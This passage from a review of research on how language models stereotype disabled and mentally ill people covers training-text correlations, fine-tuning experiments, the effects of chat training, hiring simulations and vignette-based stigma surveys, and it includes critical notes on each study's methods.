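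Dodge and colleagues compared UnifiedQA, a question-answering model derived from T5, with its training text, C4. The model had to choose between members of two ethnic groups in 294,000 questions, such as which of two women was a bad driver. It favoured Jewish people and disfavoured Arabs. In C4, 73.2 percent of the emotionally charged words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7 percent for "Arab". The gap was smaller in C4's New York Times articles and absent in its Al Jazeera articles. Dodge and colleagues say they had not shown a causal link.

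*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison and the only one here to include disability. It tests copies of models that developers saved at many points during training, using pairs of sentences from two collections, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. One sentence in each pair fits a stereotype and the other reverses it, as in "Old people can't learn new tricks" and "Young people can't learn new tricks". The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length.

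For each pair, Yahia and colleagues also calculated how strongly the training text favoured the stereotype. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), counting two words as occurring together if they were within 40 words of each other, and subtracted the PMI for the reversed version from the PMI for the stereotype. When only the describing word changes, the size of the corpus and the frequency of the group's name cancel out:

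PMI difference = log₂[(s ÷ r) × (R ÷ S)]

Here s is the number of times the group's name occurs near the stereotyped word, r is the number of times it occurs near the reversed word, and S and R are the total counts of those two words. (The researchers add 1 to each count to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose that "schizophrenic" occurs 80 times near "violent" and 5 times near "gentle", and that the corpus contains "violent" 40,000 times and "gentle" 20,000 times. "Schizophrenic" then occurs near "violent" 16 times as often as near "gentle". Because "violent" is also twice as common in the corpus, the stereotyped association is stronger by a factor of 8, or three doublings, and the difference is log₂(16 × 0.5) = log₂(8) = 3.

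The models tended to prefer the stereotype in the pairs where the text favoured it most, even after adjustments for word frequency and sentence length. The correlation was absent before training and had appeared by step 2,000, while the models were learning to predict ordinary text. Yahia and colleagues conclude that models pick up stereotypes as they learn which words go together, which is also how they learn the language.

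The timing makes it less likely that the test sentences produced the correlation, because the untrained model was tested on the same sentences. The correlation still does not establish cause, since words that often occur together may have other things in common. The researchers must have counted words related to disability, but they published correlations and did not publish the counts.

The scores for disability rose very early in training. OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute, preferred the stereotype in 33 of the 65 disability pairs before training and in 49 by step 5,000 of about 1.9 million.

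*How far can bias go?* (2024) has a similar design for gender, comparing associations in Dolma with the output of OLMo 7B, which was trained on it. All these studies relate overall frequencies in the training text to overall preferences in the model's output. They don't identify the documents that led a model to write a particular sentence.

### Changing the text to see whether the model changes

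Researchers can establish a cause by giving otherwise identical models different text. Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021) did this in *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new text. They fine-tuned copies of five models, including BERT, training each copy on 4,354 articles from one of five news sources: the New Yorker, the Guardian, Reuters, Fox News or Breitbart.

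To see what a model associated with a group, they gave it unfinished questions such as "Why are old people so bad with". They had borrowed the idea from search engines, whose suggestions for such questions supplied about 2,000 stereotypes for comparison. A model's most likely answers include words that it would give for any group, so the researchers ranked them by how typical they were:

typicality = log(probability with the group named ÷ probability with the group left blank)

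The model's most likely answers for what old people are bad with were "memory", "math", "money" and "children". Ranked by typicality, the top answers were "memory", "alcohol", "technology" and "dates". "Money" dropped out because it was a likely answer for any group.

Fine-tuning changed the answers in ways that depended on the source. One model's output described police officers as "cold", "unreliable", "deadly" and "inept" after fine-tuning on New Yorker articles, and as "polite", "loyal", "cautious" and "exceptional" after fine-tuning on Fox News articles. Articles from Fox News and Breitbart led BERT to associate Black women with violence, but articles from the other three sources did not. Some changes appeared after only about 1,000 articles.

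This is good evidence that text can cause a stereotype, because the copies differed only in the text they were last trained on. The evidence for any single stereotype is weaker. Choenni and colleagues present a few interesting examples and warn against firm conclusions about the newspapers. Their 382 groups included professions, countries and religions, but no category covered disability or mental illness.

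Fine-tuning also exaggerates the influence of any one source, because the model is trained on a thousand articles on their own at the end, rather than scattered among billions of other pages as they would be in pretraining. Crime reports about schizophrenia could probably shift a model in the same way, but the experiment doesn't show how many it would take.

Yahia and colleagues compared whole corpora by testing 25 models that the DataDecide project had trained from scratch, each with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models had the same design and amount of training but learned from different text, including C4, several versions of Dolma, and newer corpora such as FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline. Varying the corpus is also an intervention, and it is more relevant than fine-tuning because it changes the pretraining text.

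The choice of training text affected stereotyping in general. The model trained on DCLM-Baseline preferred the stereotype in 59.2 percent of all CrowS-Pairs items. When the developers kept only the 3 percent of that corpus that a program rated most educational, the figure fell to 52.0 percent. But removing Reddit from Dolma barely changed the score, which went from 56.2 to 56.3 percent.

For disability, the results were much more uniform:

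| Models | Pairs about disability: average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 models, each with different text | 74.7% | 67.7% | 83.1% |
| 10 smaller models with the same text but different random starts | 72.3% | 64.6% | 76.9% |

The average of 74.7 percent was the highest for any type of bias in CrowS-Pairs. Socioeconomic status came next, at 67.3 percent.

The ten smaller models show how much scores vary by chance. They were all trained on the same corpus, the Pile, and differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training text. Their disability scores varied about as much as those of the 25 models trained on different corpora. The differences between corpora in the first row could therefore easily be chance, so it would be a mistake to recommend the corpus with the lowest score.

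The scores are noisy partly because CrowS-Pairs has only 65 pairs about disability, so a single pair moves the score by 1.5 points. The lowest and highest of the 25 models differ by ten pairs. Yahia and colleagues don't separate mental illness from other disabilities, and with so few pairs they could hardly have done so.

The evidence does show that each of the 25 corpora produced a model that preferred the stereotype in at least two thirds of the pairs. Developers therefore can't expect to avoid the problem by switching from one ordinary web corpus to another. The text could still be the cause, because all 25 corpora consist largely of writing from the same web, and nobody had built any of them to change what it said about disability.

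### What models without chat training produced

Some researchers looked for the source of the stereotypes, while others measured how they appeared in output. The models they tested, mostly variants of BERT and GPT-2, predate ChatGPT and are now outdated. But they had no chat training, which teaches a model to be polite, so their output shows more directly what a model learns from its corpus.

Most of these models only fill in blanks. Hassan and colleagues tested BERT this way and found more negative words in sentences about disabled people. They also varied gender and race in their sentences, because a disabled Black woman may face a different prejudice from a disabled white man. Magee and colleagues applied the same idea to the GPT-2 family, which writes whole sentences. They argued that methods for removing one kind of bias at a time, such as gender bias, can miss bias that appears only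 when a description combines several traits.

In *A Study of Implicit Bias in Pretrained Language Models against People with Disabilities*, Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2022) ran substitution tests on a range of popular models, from word vectors to newer systems like BERT, and found significant bias against disabled people in all of them. This suggests that the bias found earlier in BERT was not specific to that model. The result is consistent with the later finding that 25 different corpora all led to the same preference.

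In *Gendered Mental Health Stigma in Masked Language Models*, Lin, Njoo and colleagues (2022) studied gender in masked models, which fill in blanks. They used clinical psychology research to write sentences about having a mental health condition, left the subject blank, and compared how readily the models supplied a female or a male one. The models filled the blank with a female subject 32 percent of the time and a male subject 19 percent. The remaining answers were not clearly either. The gap was wider for sentences about seeking treatment.

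Part of this gap may be accurate, since women receive more diagnoses of depression and anxiety than men and are more likely to seek help. But even an accurate gap can do harm. Psychologists have found that people tend to overlook mental illness in men, and a system that associates mental illness with women could do the same. Lin and colleagues also found that some models associated anger, blame and pity more with women who had a mental health condition than with men who had one, which diagnosis rates don't explain.

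The broadest of these studies is *Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Masked Language Models and Downstream Sentiment Classification Tasks* (Mei, Fereidooni and Caliskan, 2023). The researchers compared the 93 groups, which include people with mental illnesses, disabilities, diseases and drug addictions, with 29 groups that carry no stigma. The researchers based their sentences on a psychological scale of social distance, which measures how willing someone would be to have a group member as a neighbour or colleague, for example.

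Six models completed the sentences, and people judged whether the words the models supplied were negative. On average, the probability of a negative word was about 20 percent higher for the stigmatised groups. These groups are very different, so the average is not an estimate for schizophrenia or for mental illness as a whole.

Mei and colleagues also tested sentiment classifiers built from these models. The classifiers were more likely to label a sentence as negative if it mentioned mental illness or disability. The correlation between a model's bias when filling in blanks and the bias of the classifier built from it was 0.79. A company that used such a classifier to sort customer reviews or job applications could therefore inherit the model's prejudice, even if it never used the model to generate text.

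Together, these studies are strong evidence that early models wrote more negatively about disabled and mentally ill people than about others. But their figures measure negativity or gender, not violence, so they are much weaker evidence of how often the models portrayed such people as violent, homeless or addicted, the association that Hutchinson and colleagues had found in online comments.

### Did larger models stereotype more?

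Between 2019 and 2023, developers improved language models mostly by making them larger. If larger models relied less on crude associations, stereotyping might have decreased without special effort.

In early results, by contrast, larger models chose stereotypes more often. Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2021) tested three sizes of GPT-2 in the paper that introduced *StereoSet*. The smallest chose the stereotype in 56.4 percent of cases, the medium one in 58.2 percent and the large one in 60.1 percent. The larger models were also better at choosing a meaningful sentence over a meaningless one. Yahia and colleagues argue that models learn stereotypes and language from the same patterns. If so, a model that fits its training text more closely will also fit the prejudices in it more closely, which would explain both trends.

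StereoSet covers gender, profession, race and religion, so its result is not direct evidence about disability. The much larger *Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), which gathered more than 200 tests from hundreds of researchers, similarly found that social bias typically increased with model size when the context was ambiguous, and that a suitable prompt could reduce it.

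Yahia and colleagues published scores that allow a rough comparison for disability. The ten small models in the table above each have 410 million parameters. Pythia 1B, which is from the same family and was trained on the same corpus, has about a billion. Across all types of bias, it preferred the stereotype in 55.9 percent of pairs, while the highest score among the ten small models was 52.8 percent. This supports the view that size increases stereotyping.

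For disability alone, Pythia 1B scored 78.5 percent, again higher than any of the small models. It had 51 of the 65 pairs, and the best-matched small model had 50. The comparison can't settle whether larger models stereotyped disabled people more, because the difference is one pair and there is only one larger model, but it gives no sign that they did so less.

Size can also change a model's stereotypes. Choenni and colleagues compared the emotions, such as fear, anger or trust, that models associated with each social group. The associations in RoBERTa and BART, two different models trained on the same text, were moderately correlated (0.44). But the associations in the base and large versions of a single model showed little or no correlation, even though both versions were trained on the same text in the same way. A developer who finds that a small model describes people with schizophrenia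 fairly therefore can't assume that the large version will too.

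## Chat training and the shift to cheerful portrayals of disability

Most of the models in the studies above were trained only to predict text. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, most people have used models that also went through chat training, and these models write about disability in a very different tone. When asked for a post by a disabled person, they usually write a cheerful one, often more cheerful than the posts disabled people write themselves.

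### What ratings can and cannot change

Chat training usually starts with example conversations for the model to imitate. The model then writes several answers to the same request, and people or another program rate them. The training program makes highly rated answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour. If the program balanced ratings and penalty perfectly, the result would be:

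new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(rating ÷ β) ÷ Z

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model is asked for a social media post by a blind person. Before the rating stage, it writes a despairing post 60 percent of the time, an inspirational one 30 percent of the time and one about an ordinary day 10 percent of the time. Raters give the despairing post 0 and the other two 2 each, and β is 1. The despairing post keeps its weight of 0.6, while the other two weights are multiplied by e², or about 7.4, and become 2.2 and 0.74. Dividing by the total gives 17 percent despairing, 62 percent inspirational and 21 percent ordinary.

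Despairing posts have become much rarer, but inspirational posts are still three times as common as ordinary ones. The raters liked these two kinds equally, so their ratings didn't change the ratio from pretraining. Real training only approximates the formula, but ratings still correct the differences that raters notice and reward.

The procedure also does not delete the link between blindness and despair, and a kind of request that the raters never saw may still bring it out. The chat models that continued the story of Nick, who was applying for a room, still made the flatmates less welcoming when he was ill, although the same models gave mild answers to direct questions about stigma.

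### Kinder words and new complaints

Li, Kamaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Ableism in Large Language Models*, had models invent characters and write stories that combined disability with gender and social class. GPT-4's texts were more positive than GPT-3.5's on two automatic measures. VADER adds up positive and negative words from a list, and a measure called regard estimates how favourably a text presents a group of people.

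GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had both gone through chat training, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect. They also differed in other ways, including their pretraining. A cleaner test would compare one model before and after chat training. This is possible with open models such as OLMo 2, because the Allen Institute publishes versions from both stages.

Li and colleagues also warned about "inspiration porn", the portrayal of disabled people in order to motivate everyone else. The Australian comedian Stella Young popularised the term in a 2014 talk. A typical example is a poster of a child running on artificial legs above a slogan about having no excuses. The poster would get a high sentiment score.

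Disabled people had noticed problems of this kind in model output before the scores improved. In 19 focus groups for *I wouldn’t say offensive but* (Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues, 2023), 56 people with disabilities asked a dialogue model about disability. As the participant's remark in the title suggests, their objections went beyond open insults to include misunderstandings and subtle stereotypes, sometimes in answers that were otherwise helpful. Wu and Ebling (2024), in *Investigating Ableism in LLMs through Multi-turn Conversation*, observed that models drew attention to a disability in patronising ways or implied that nobody would expect a disabled person to overcome a challenge.

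Portrayals of race had also shifted from hostile stereotypes toward flattering ones. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe themselves as people of various races and genders, then checked the descriptions against a psychologists' list of stereotypes about Black people. "Violent", "dangerous" and "criminal" never appeared, but "tall" and "athletic" did. Overall, the models used words from stereotype lists more often than people who had answered the same prompt.

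### Invented posts and real ones

The most detailed comparison for disability is *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, by Marco Bombieri, Simone Paolo Ponzetto and Marco Rospocher. They used three chat models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral 8x7B. They prompted each model to imagine being a person with autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy, depression or simply "a disability", and to write a social media post introducing themselves. The post also had to do one of six things, such as share the day's emotions or ask for advice. Each model wrote ten posts for each of the 36 resulting prompts, for a total of 1,080 posts.

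For comparison, the researchers collected 1,250 posts from six Reddit forums, one for disability in general and one for each of the five conditions. They used Mixtral to find posts in which the writers described their own disability, and three people checked the selection.

The sentiment analysis program VADER rated 99.7 percent of GPT-4o-mini's posts and 96.4 percent of Gemini's as positive, with Mixtral in between. It rated 53 percent of the Reddit posts as negative. A second program, which detects signs of depression, found moderate signs in 26 percent of the Reddit posts and severe signs in another 20 percent. It found moderate signs in 4 percent of Gemini's posts, in one of Mixtral's and in none of GPT-4o-mini's.

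Bombieri and colleagues then looked for the words that set the two collections apart, using the log-odds z-score that Hutchinson and colleagues had applied to online comments. The words below come from their lists of terms with emotional associations:

| More typical of generated posts | z-score | More typical of Reddit posts | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| community | 17.1 | job | 10.2 |
| inclusion | 10.7 | pain | 9.1 |
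| journey | 10.4 | doctor | 6.9 |
| grateful | 9.3 | money | 6.0 |
| victory | 4.6 | suicidal | 3.5 |
| stigma | 3.1 | unemployed | 2.5 |
| depression | 2.8 | homeless | 2.2 |

The generated posts often follow the same plot, in which a challenge leads to growth and then to acceptance. Gemini's autistic character says that autism brings "unique perspectives and talents". By contrast, an autistic writer on Reddit describes always being close to a meltdown and finding even simple tasks stressful, without drawing a lesson at the end.

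"Depression" and "disability" are more typical of the generated posts, while "depressed" (with a score of 5.5) and "disabled" are more typical of the real Reddit posts. The prompts contained "depression" and "disability", so the models may partly have been repeating their instructions.

### When removing a stereotype removes a hardship

Hutchinson and colleagues found that words including "homeless" were more common in comments about mental illness than in other comments. In the newer study, disabled people use the word about their own concerns more than the models do when writing as disabled people. If a developer trained a model never to mention homelessness when discussing disability, the model would do better on a count of stereotypes, but its portrayal of disabled people would omit a real problem.

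The evidence for "homeless" is weak because its score of 2.2 is barely above the threshold of 1.96, and the evidence for "unemployed" is only slightly stronger. The scores for "job", "pain" and "money" are far too high to be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that the models left out trouble with health, work and money in general.

The forum sample probably exaggerates the contrast in tone. People are more likely to post on a depression forum in a bad week than a good one, and about one in six of the Reddit posts came from that forum. Bombieri and colleagues point out that the forums are presented as places to share experiences and make friends, not to complain. But every prompt asked for an introduction, while most Reddit users were not introducing themselves, and people are usually upbeat when they introduce themselves to strangers.

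VADER can also give a lower score to a practical post about pain relief because it contains the word "pain", and nobody with a disability assessed the generated posts. The figures of 53 percent negative and 96 percent positive therefore do not measure how far the models' portrayals differ from disabled people's lives.

GPT-4o-mini wrote 60 posts as a person with depression, some of them about that day's emotions, and the program detected no sign of depression in any of them. This result hardly depends on the forums. Some people with depression write cheerful posts, but it is hard to believe that all 60 posts would be cheerful.

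Bombieri and colleagues also generated 1,080 posts by "a person", with no disability mentioned, and almost all of these were positive too. Much of the cheerfulness is therefore common to the social media posts these models write and not specific to disability.

The disabled characters were cheerful about different things. Posts by "a person" were more likely to contain "career", "adventure", "festival" and "dinner", while posts by disabled characters were more likely to contain "advocate", "struggle", "proud" and "victory". In one printed example from GPT-4o-mini, "a person" hikes in a nature reserve and has avocado toast with friends, while a blind person campaigns for accessibility.

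The disabled characters' posts were also slightly more negative. Among the words most typical of them, 39 percent of the emotional associations were negative, compared with 21 percent for the other characters. Bombieri and colleagues attribute the optimism to human ratings and safety filters, and the negativity to web text. They tested neither explanation, but both fit how chat training works.

### What happens when two managers discuss a candidate

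Hiring discussions give models more occasion to express doubts than social media posts, which encourage optimism. In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) had six chat models write conversations between two managers about a candidate for a job as a teacher or software developer. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Every candidate was 35 and had five years of relevant experience. One profile described a candidate with no disability. The other 46 described candidates who were blind, were autistic or had cerebral palsy, and most of these also specified a gender, a nationality or an Indian caste. The models wrote five conversations for each combination of profile, job and model, for a total of 2,820.

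The researchers defined eight harms with the help of four experts who had disabilities themselves:

| Harm | What the managers do | Share of conversations, average of six models |
|---|---|---|
| One-size-fits-all ableism | Treat everyone with the same disability as alike | 90% |
| Infantilization | Doubt the candidate's competence or independence | 71% |
| Technoableism | Present technology as a way to fix the disability | 92% |
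| Anticipated ableism | Worry about other people's reactions, such as those of parents | 82% |
| Ability saviorism | Offer help without evidence that the candidate wants it | 90% |
| Inspiration porn | Admire the candidate for having the disability | 46% |
| Superhumanization | Credit the candidate with extraordinary gifts | 66% |
| Tokenism | Value the candidate mainly for the sake of diversity | 65% |

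Of the conversations about disabled candidates, 99.7 percent (all but about eight) contained at least one harm, compared with 43.3 percent (26 of 60) of those about the candidate with no disability.

That comparison is much weaker than it looks, because the measures barely apply to the baseline candidate. Five of the eight definitions require the managers to comment on the candidate's disability, and this candidate had none. The other three concern people the managers praise or value for their identity, and the profile gave no gender, nationality or caste.

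The baseline reached 43.3 percent only because Phutane and colleagues listed the disability in the profile as "none". The models' output often included remarks about this, such as a manager mentioning the money saved on accommodations, and these remarks were counted as harms. The researchers left gender out of a profile when they had not assigned one, because the output tended to include comments on every line. If they had done the same with disability, the baseline might have been close to zero, and the gap would have been larger without any change in how the models treated disabled candidates.

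The claim that some harms were up to 58 times as common for disabled candidates has the same weakness. No harm can occur in more than 100 percent of conversations, so a 58-fold increase means that the harm occurred in at most 1.7 percent of baseline conversations. The multiple reflects how rare the harm was in the baseline more than how bad the conversations about disabled candidates were.

The 99.7 percent figure depends on broad definitions, though it does not need a baseline. GPT-4.1's line "with the right tools, they can be just as productive as anyone else" counts as technoableism because, Phutane and colleagues argue, it makes a blind candidate's ability conditional on equipment. But in many countries the law requires employers to consider adjustments such as a screen reader, and some candidates would be glad to hear managers discuss one. The profile also gave the managers little else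 to talk about.

Three researchers labelled the first conversations for these harms, and their agreement rose with practice from 0.37 in the first round to 0.71 in the third, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A version of GPT-5 matched the human labels fairly well in tests and then labelled most of the remaining conversations.

Comparisons among disabled candidates are more reliable, because every definition applies to all of them. The models were more likely to treat autistic candidates as gifted, and Gemini 2.5 suggested that an autistic candidate might write "bug-free code". They dwelt on technology when discussing blind candidates. They made inspirational remarks more often about teachers than about software developers. The last three harms in the table increased by 10 to 51 percent for disabled candidates who were also women, transgender or Dalit (the group at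 the bottom of the traditional caste hierarchy), compared with 6 percent for men and Brahmins.

The models also differed in how often managers doubted the candidate's competence or independence, which happened in 34 percent of Claude 3.7's conversations and 88 percent of DeepSeek-V3's. A gap that wide suggests that a developer's choices can affect the rate, although the study can't show which choices do.

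The conversations are polite, and standard filters for toxic language would pass them all. Perspective scored none of them above 0.3. A developer who relied on such a filter to detect prejudice would find nothing to fix. But the most common harms in the table come from managers who doubt the candidate, want to rescue him or talk about equipment. Their remarks are much less cheerful than the social media posts.

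### Asking the same question with and without a disability

In *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) tested the everyday advice given by 21 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They wrote 234 neutral questions, such as "How do I plan for an emergency fund?", and nine versions of each that added a type of disability, which made 2,106 further questions. The models answered both sets. The researchers scored the tone of the answers with VADER and regard, and used another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, to judge their accuracy and usefulness.

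The main result is the share of pairs in which the disability version received an answer that scored at least 5 percent worse. Some of the results by type of disability were:

| Disability in the question | Worse on regard | Worse on VADER | Worse on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 61% | 67% | 42% |
| Mobility | 63% | 62% | 42% |
| Speech | 56% | 60% | 48% |
| Mental health and behavioural | 47% | 44% | 37% |

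These shares of worse-scoring answers can be high even when there is no bias. If mentioning a disability made no difference and the scores varied only by chance, perhaps 45 percent of the disability answers would score at least 5 percent worse, 45 percent would score at least 5 percent better, and 10 percent would fall in between. The tone figures for mental health are about that size, so they are not evidence of a more negative tone. The 67 percent for hearing is well above what chance would produce.

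Panda and colleagues also compared average scores for all disabilities combined and found a statistically significant drop in tone and quality for every model. So some difference is real, but it isn't necessarily prejudice. Useful advice about taking a cruise in a wheelchair has to mention obstacles, which lowers its sentiment score.

The factual errors are harder to excuse. Some answers recommended screen readers, which turn text into speech, to people with hearing impairments. One recommended a nonexistent credit card for people with mental health conditions. Larger models generally made fewer such errors, but their tone was no better.

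Panda and colleagues suggest that the gaps for mental health are small because developers moderate this subject heavily, which makes the models cautious and sometimes vague, but they did not test this. In a related study, *Who Gets Left Behind?*, Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models 35 general questions, such as how to make workplaces more accessible, and counted which of nine types of disability came up in the answers. GPT-4.1 did best, but its answers covered only 64 percent of the types on average. Most models covered vision, hearing and mobility well but often left out speech and mental health, so a pleasant answer can still be of no use to someone with bipolar disorder.

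### Four students and a group assignment

Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, studied relations between people instead of single descriptions. They had GPT-4o-mini write the words and actions of four characters in a student dormitory who had an afternoon to finish a group assignment. One character was autistic, and the others knew it. The researchers rotated this role among the four. They ran 120 simulations, and after each conversation they had the model answer interview questions as each speaker.

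When the question did not mention autism, non-autistic characters reported difficulties in 58 percent of conversations with the autistic student and 43 percent of conversations with each other. This is the fairest comparison in the study because the question was worded the same way in both cases. The statistical test treats all 1,336 answers as independent, though many came from the same simulation, so the difference is less certain than the reported significance suggests.

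Other questions were directly about autism, which may have prompted the answers. In 77 percent of cases, non-autistic characters said they had treated the autistic student differently. The autistic characters barely noticed, rating how differently they had been treated at only 2.2 out of 10 and how well at 9.2. The autistic characters blamed difficulties on the other person not being autistic in 76 percent of cases, while the non-autistic characters blamed autism in 35 percent.

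In their explanations, the non-autistic students are patient and supportive, and check on the autistic student's progress. The autistic student is grateful and easily overwhelmed. When Ayesha, one of the four, is the autistic student, her profile describes her as "curious, determined, independent, autistic", but the others still have to help her take part.

Real autistic people do report difficulties in groups, and many want clear communication. Park and colleagues object that the model presents these difficulties as one-sided. They contrast this with the "double empathy problem", the idea that autistic and non-autistic people misread each other and share responsibility for the misunderstanding. The study had no human students for comparison, so it can't show whether the model exaggerates how often such difficulties arise. It does show that a model can use considerate language about someone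 and still portray them as not very capable on their own.

### Did chat training solve the problem or replace it?

On one reading, chat training has largely eliminated negative tone. Sentiment became more positive between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and hardly any of the posts that Bombieri and colleagues generated were negative. Chat models can also help people avoid prejudiced language. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), disabled participants agreed with GPT-4o's notes on ableist wording as much as with those written by trained members of the disability community.

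However, another study with disabled participants suggests that models miss some of the harm. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), 190 disabled people rated comments from a set of 200 social media comments, 175 of which were ableist. Toxicity filters and chat models, including versions of GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and Llama, rated the ableist comments as less toxic than the participants did. If a developer uses such a model to rate answers during chat training, condescending answers may receive high ratings and become more common.

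There is stronger evidence for the other reading, that chat training replaced one stereotype with another. Models from 2024 and 2025 produce stereotypes such as the brave campaigner, the gifted autistic programmer and the grateful student who needs looking after. But "replaced" is imprecise, because models would have already learned the inspirational stereotype in pretraining, along with the gloomier ones. News stories and charity appeals used it long before chat models existed. In the invented example of the blind person's post, chat training made the inspirational version the most likely choice but did not create it.

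The older associations also persist. Bombieri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which chat models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, filled in questionnaires as if they were disabled people. The models' answers described them as having less education, lower incomes and less satisfaction with life. Disabled people do have lower incomes on average, so this is not necessarily prejudice, but it shows that the models had kept the association that their social media posts left out. Park and colleagues describe an earlier test in which ChatGPT compared two CVs that were identical except that one mentioned disability. ChatGPT often praised that CV more warmly but subtly played down the candidate's experience.

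The newest models whose portrayals these studies tested, Claude 3.7, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, date from the first half of 2025. By late 2026 they are several generations old, so their scores may not match those of current models.

The shift in tone has also been found mainly for disability, not for the conditions that people most often associate with violence. Depression was the only psychiatric condition among Bombieri and colleagues' characters, and the hiring study included none. A model could write a cheerful post for a blind student and still treat a man with schizophrenia as a threat, so researchers also test models with vignettes, short descriptions of people with a specific diagnosis.

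## How chat models judge people described as mentally ill

Sociologists used vignettes in opinion surveys long before researchers gave them to chat models, so researchers can compare a model's answers with those of the public, whose writing the model learned from.

### How the public answers

The usual vignettes come from the US National Stigma Studies, which surveyed American adults in 1996, 2006 and 2018. In the procedure described in *Trends in Public Stigma of Mental Illness in the US, 1996-2018* (Pescosolido, Halpern-Manners and colleagues, 2021), an interviewer reads one vignette aloud and gives the respondent a printed copy. The character has symptoms of schizophrenia, major depression or alcohol dependence, or, in the control version, only "daily troubles" such as occasional worry and poor sleep. The vignette never names a diagnosis, and the character's sex, race and education vary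 at random.

In one version of the schizophrenia vignette, a man believes that people are spying on him. He skips meals, stays in his room, paces at night and hears voices that tell him what to do. In the vignette on alcohol dependence, a man needs to drink twice as much as before to feel the same effect, has tried and failed to cut down, and keeps cancelling plans. Neither man threatens or hurts anyone.

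Five questions ask how willing the respondent would be to have various kinds of contact with the character, and another asks how likely the character is to be violent towards other people. Subica and Link (2024), in *Mental Illness Stigma in Black, Latina/o, and Asian Americans*, give the answers of 480 American adults in 2018 for two of the vignettes:

| Answer | Depression | Schizophrenia |
|---|---|---|
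| Unwilling to make friends | 13% | 35% |
| Unwilling to spend an evening socialising | 19% | 46% |
| Unwilling to live next door | 18% | 48% |
| Unwilling to work closely on a job | 30% | 68% |
| Unwilling to have the person marry into the family | 42% | 71% |
| Violence towards others likely | 34% | 69% |
| Average of the six | 26% | 56% |

People expect violence from someone with alcohol dependence about as often as from someone with schizophrenia. According to Psychiatric News' *Stigma Linking Mental Illness, Violence Has Increased, Study Finds* (2019), the share of respondents who expected it was close to or above 60 percent for both conditions.

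Public attitudes toward depression and schizophrenia have moved further apart. Pescosolido and colleagues found that the share of people unwilling to work closely with a character with depression fell by 18 percentage points between 2006 and 2018, while the share who expected violence from a character with schizophrenia rose by 16 points between 1996 and 2018. *Time trends in public stigma* (Schomerus, 2025) reports the same split in several countries. Newspaper coverage in England and Germany became more sympathetic about depression but not about schizophrenia, so a model could have learned the difference from the news or from what ordinary people write.

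Answers also vary by country. *Mental illness stigma and treatment-seeking willingness in Japan* (Subica and Nagata, 2026) found that Japanese adults wanted more distance from the characters than Americans did but were less likely to think them dangerous. Avoiding people and fearing them are therefore separate attitudes, and a score that averages the two can hide which one a respondent holds.

### Five models take the survey

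Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health*, gave the American vignettes to GPT-4o, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and the older Llama 2 70B. They used 18 versions of each vignette, one for every combination of two genders, three races and three levels of education, for a total of 72. They asked each model 14 questions about each version, or 1,008 questions in all. The six questions in the table above measured stigma, and most of the others were about causes, such as genes or upbringing.

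GPT-4o gave a stigmatising answer 38 percent of the time, and Llama 3.1 405B 75 percent of the time. For alcohol dependence alone, the figures were 43 and 79 percent. Every model except the smallest Llama showed significantly more stigma towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than towards depression, and none showed stigma towards the control. All five models answered "not willing" every time they were asked about having the character with alcohol dependence marry into the family.

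Larger models did not consistently show less stigma. Llama 3.1 405B showed more stigma than the 70B version but less than the 8B version. The results for Llama 2 mean little, because it gave a properly formatted answer to only 198 of the 1,008 questions.

Some of these questions don't suit a program, which has no neighbours or family. Moore and colleagues also told each model to act as an expert therapist, and therapists have professional reasons not to befriend clients or work alongside them. The role cannot fully explain the results, since the models accepted the characters with daily troubles while playing the same role. But they may have treated only the ill characters as clients.

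The question about violence avoids this problem because the right answer does not depend on who is answering. Llama 3.1 405B almost always answered that the character with schizophrenia was likely to be violent. Some concern is reasonable, because he appears to be in a first, untreated psychosis, and 37 percent of such people had been violent in the studies that Swanson and colleagues reviewed. But most had not, and the vignette describes a man who has withdrawn to his bedroom.

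### Do the models exceed the public or match it?

Moore and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o showed less stigma than the public towards depression and about as much towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence. However, they appear to misdescribe the public's views. They write that Americans in 2018 showed less stigma towards schizophrenia than towards depression, but the answers in the table show the reverse.

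The published figures allow a rough comparison without it. The models' overall averages must leave out the control, because with a score of zero for the control Llama 3.1 405B could not have reached 75 percent. They therefore cover three conditions with equal numbers of vignettes. Taking out alcohol dependence leaves the average for depression and schizophrenia:

- GPT-4o: (3 × 38 − 43) ÷ 2 = 35.5 percent
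- Llama 3.1 405B: (3 × 75 − 79) ÷ 2 = 73 percent
- US public: (26 + 56) ÷ 2 = 41 percent

On this measure, GPT-4o is slightly more tolerant than the public and Llama 3.1 405B is much less so.

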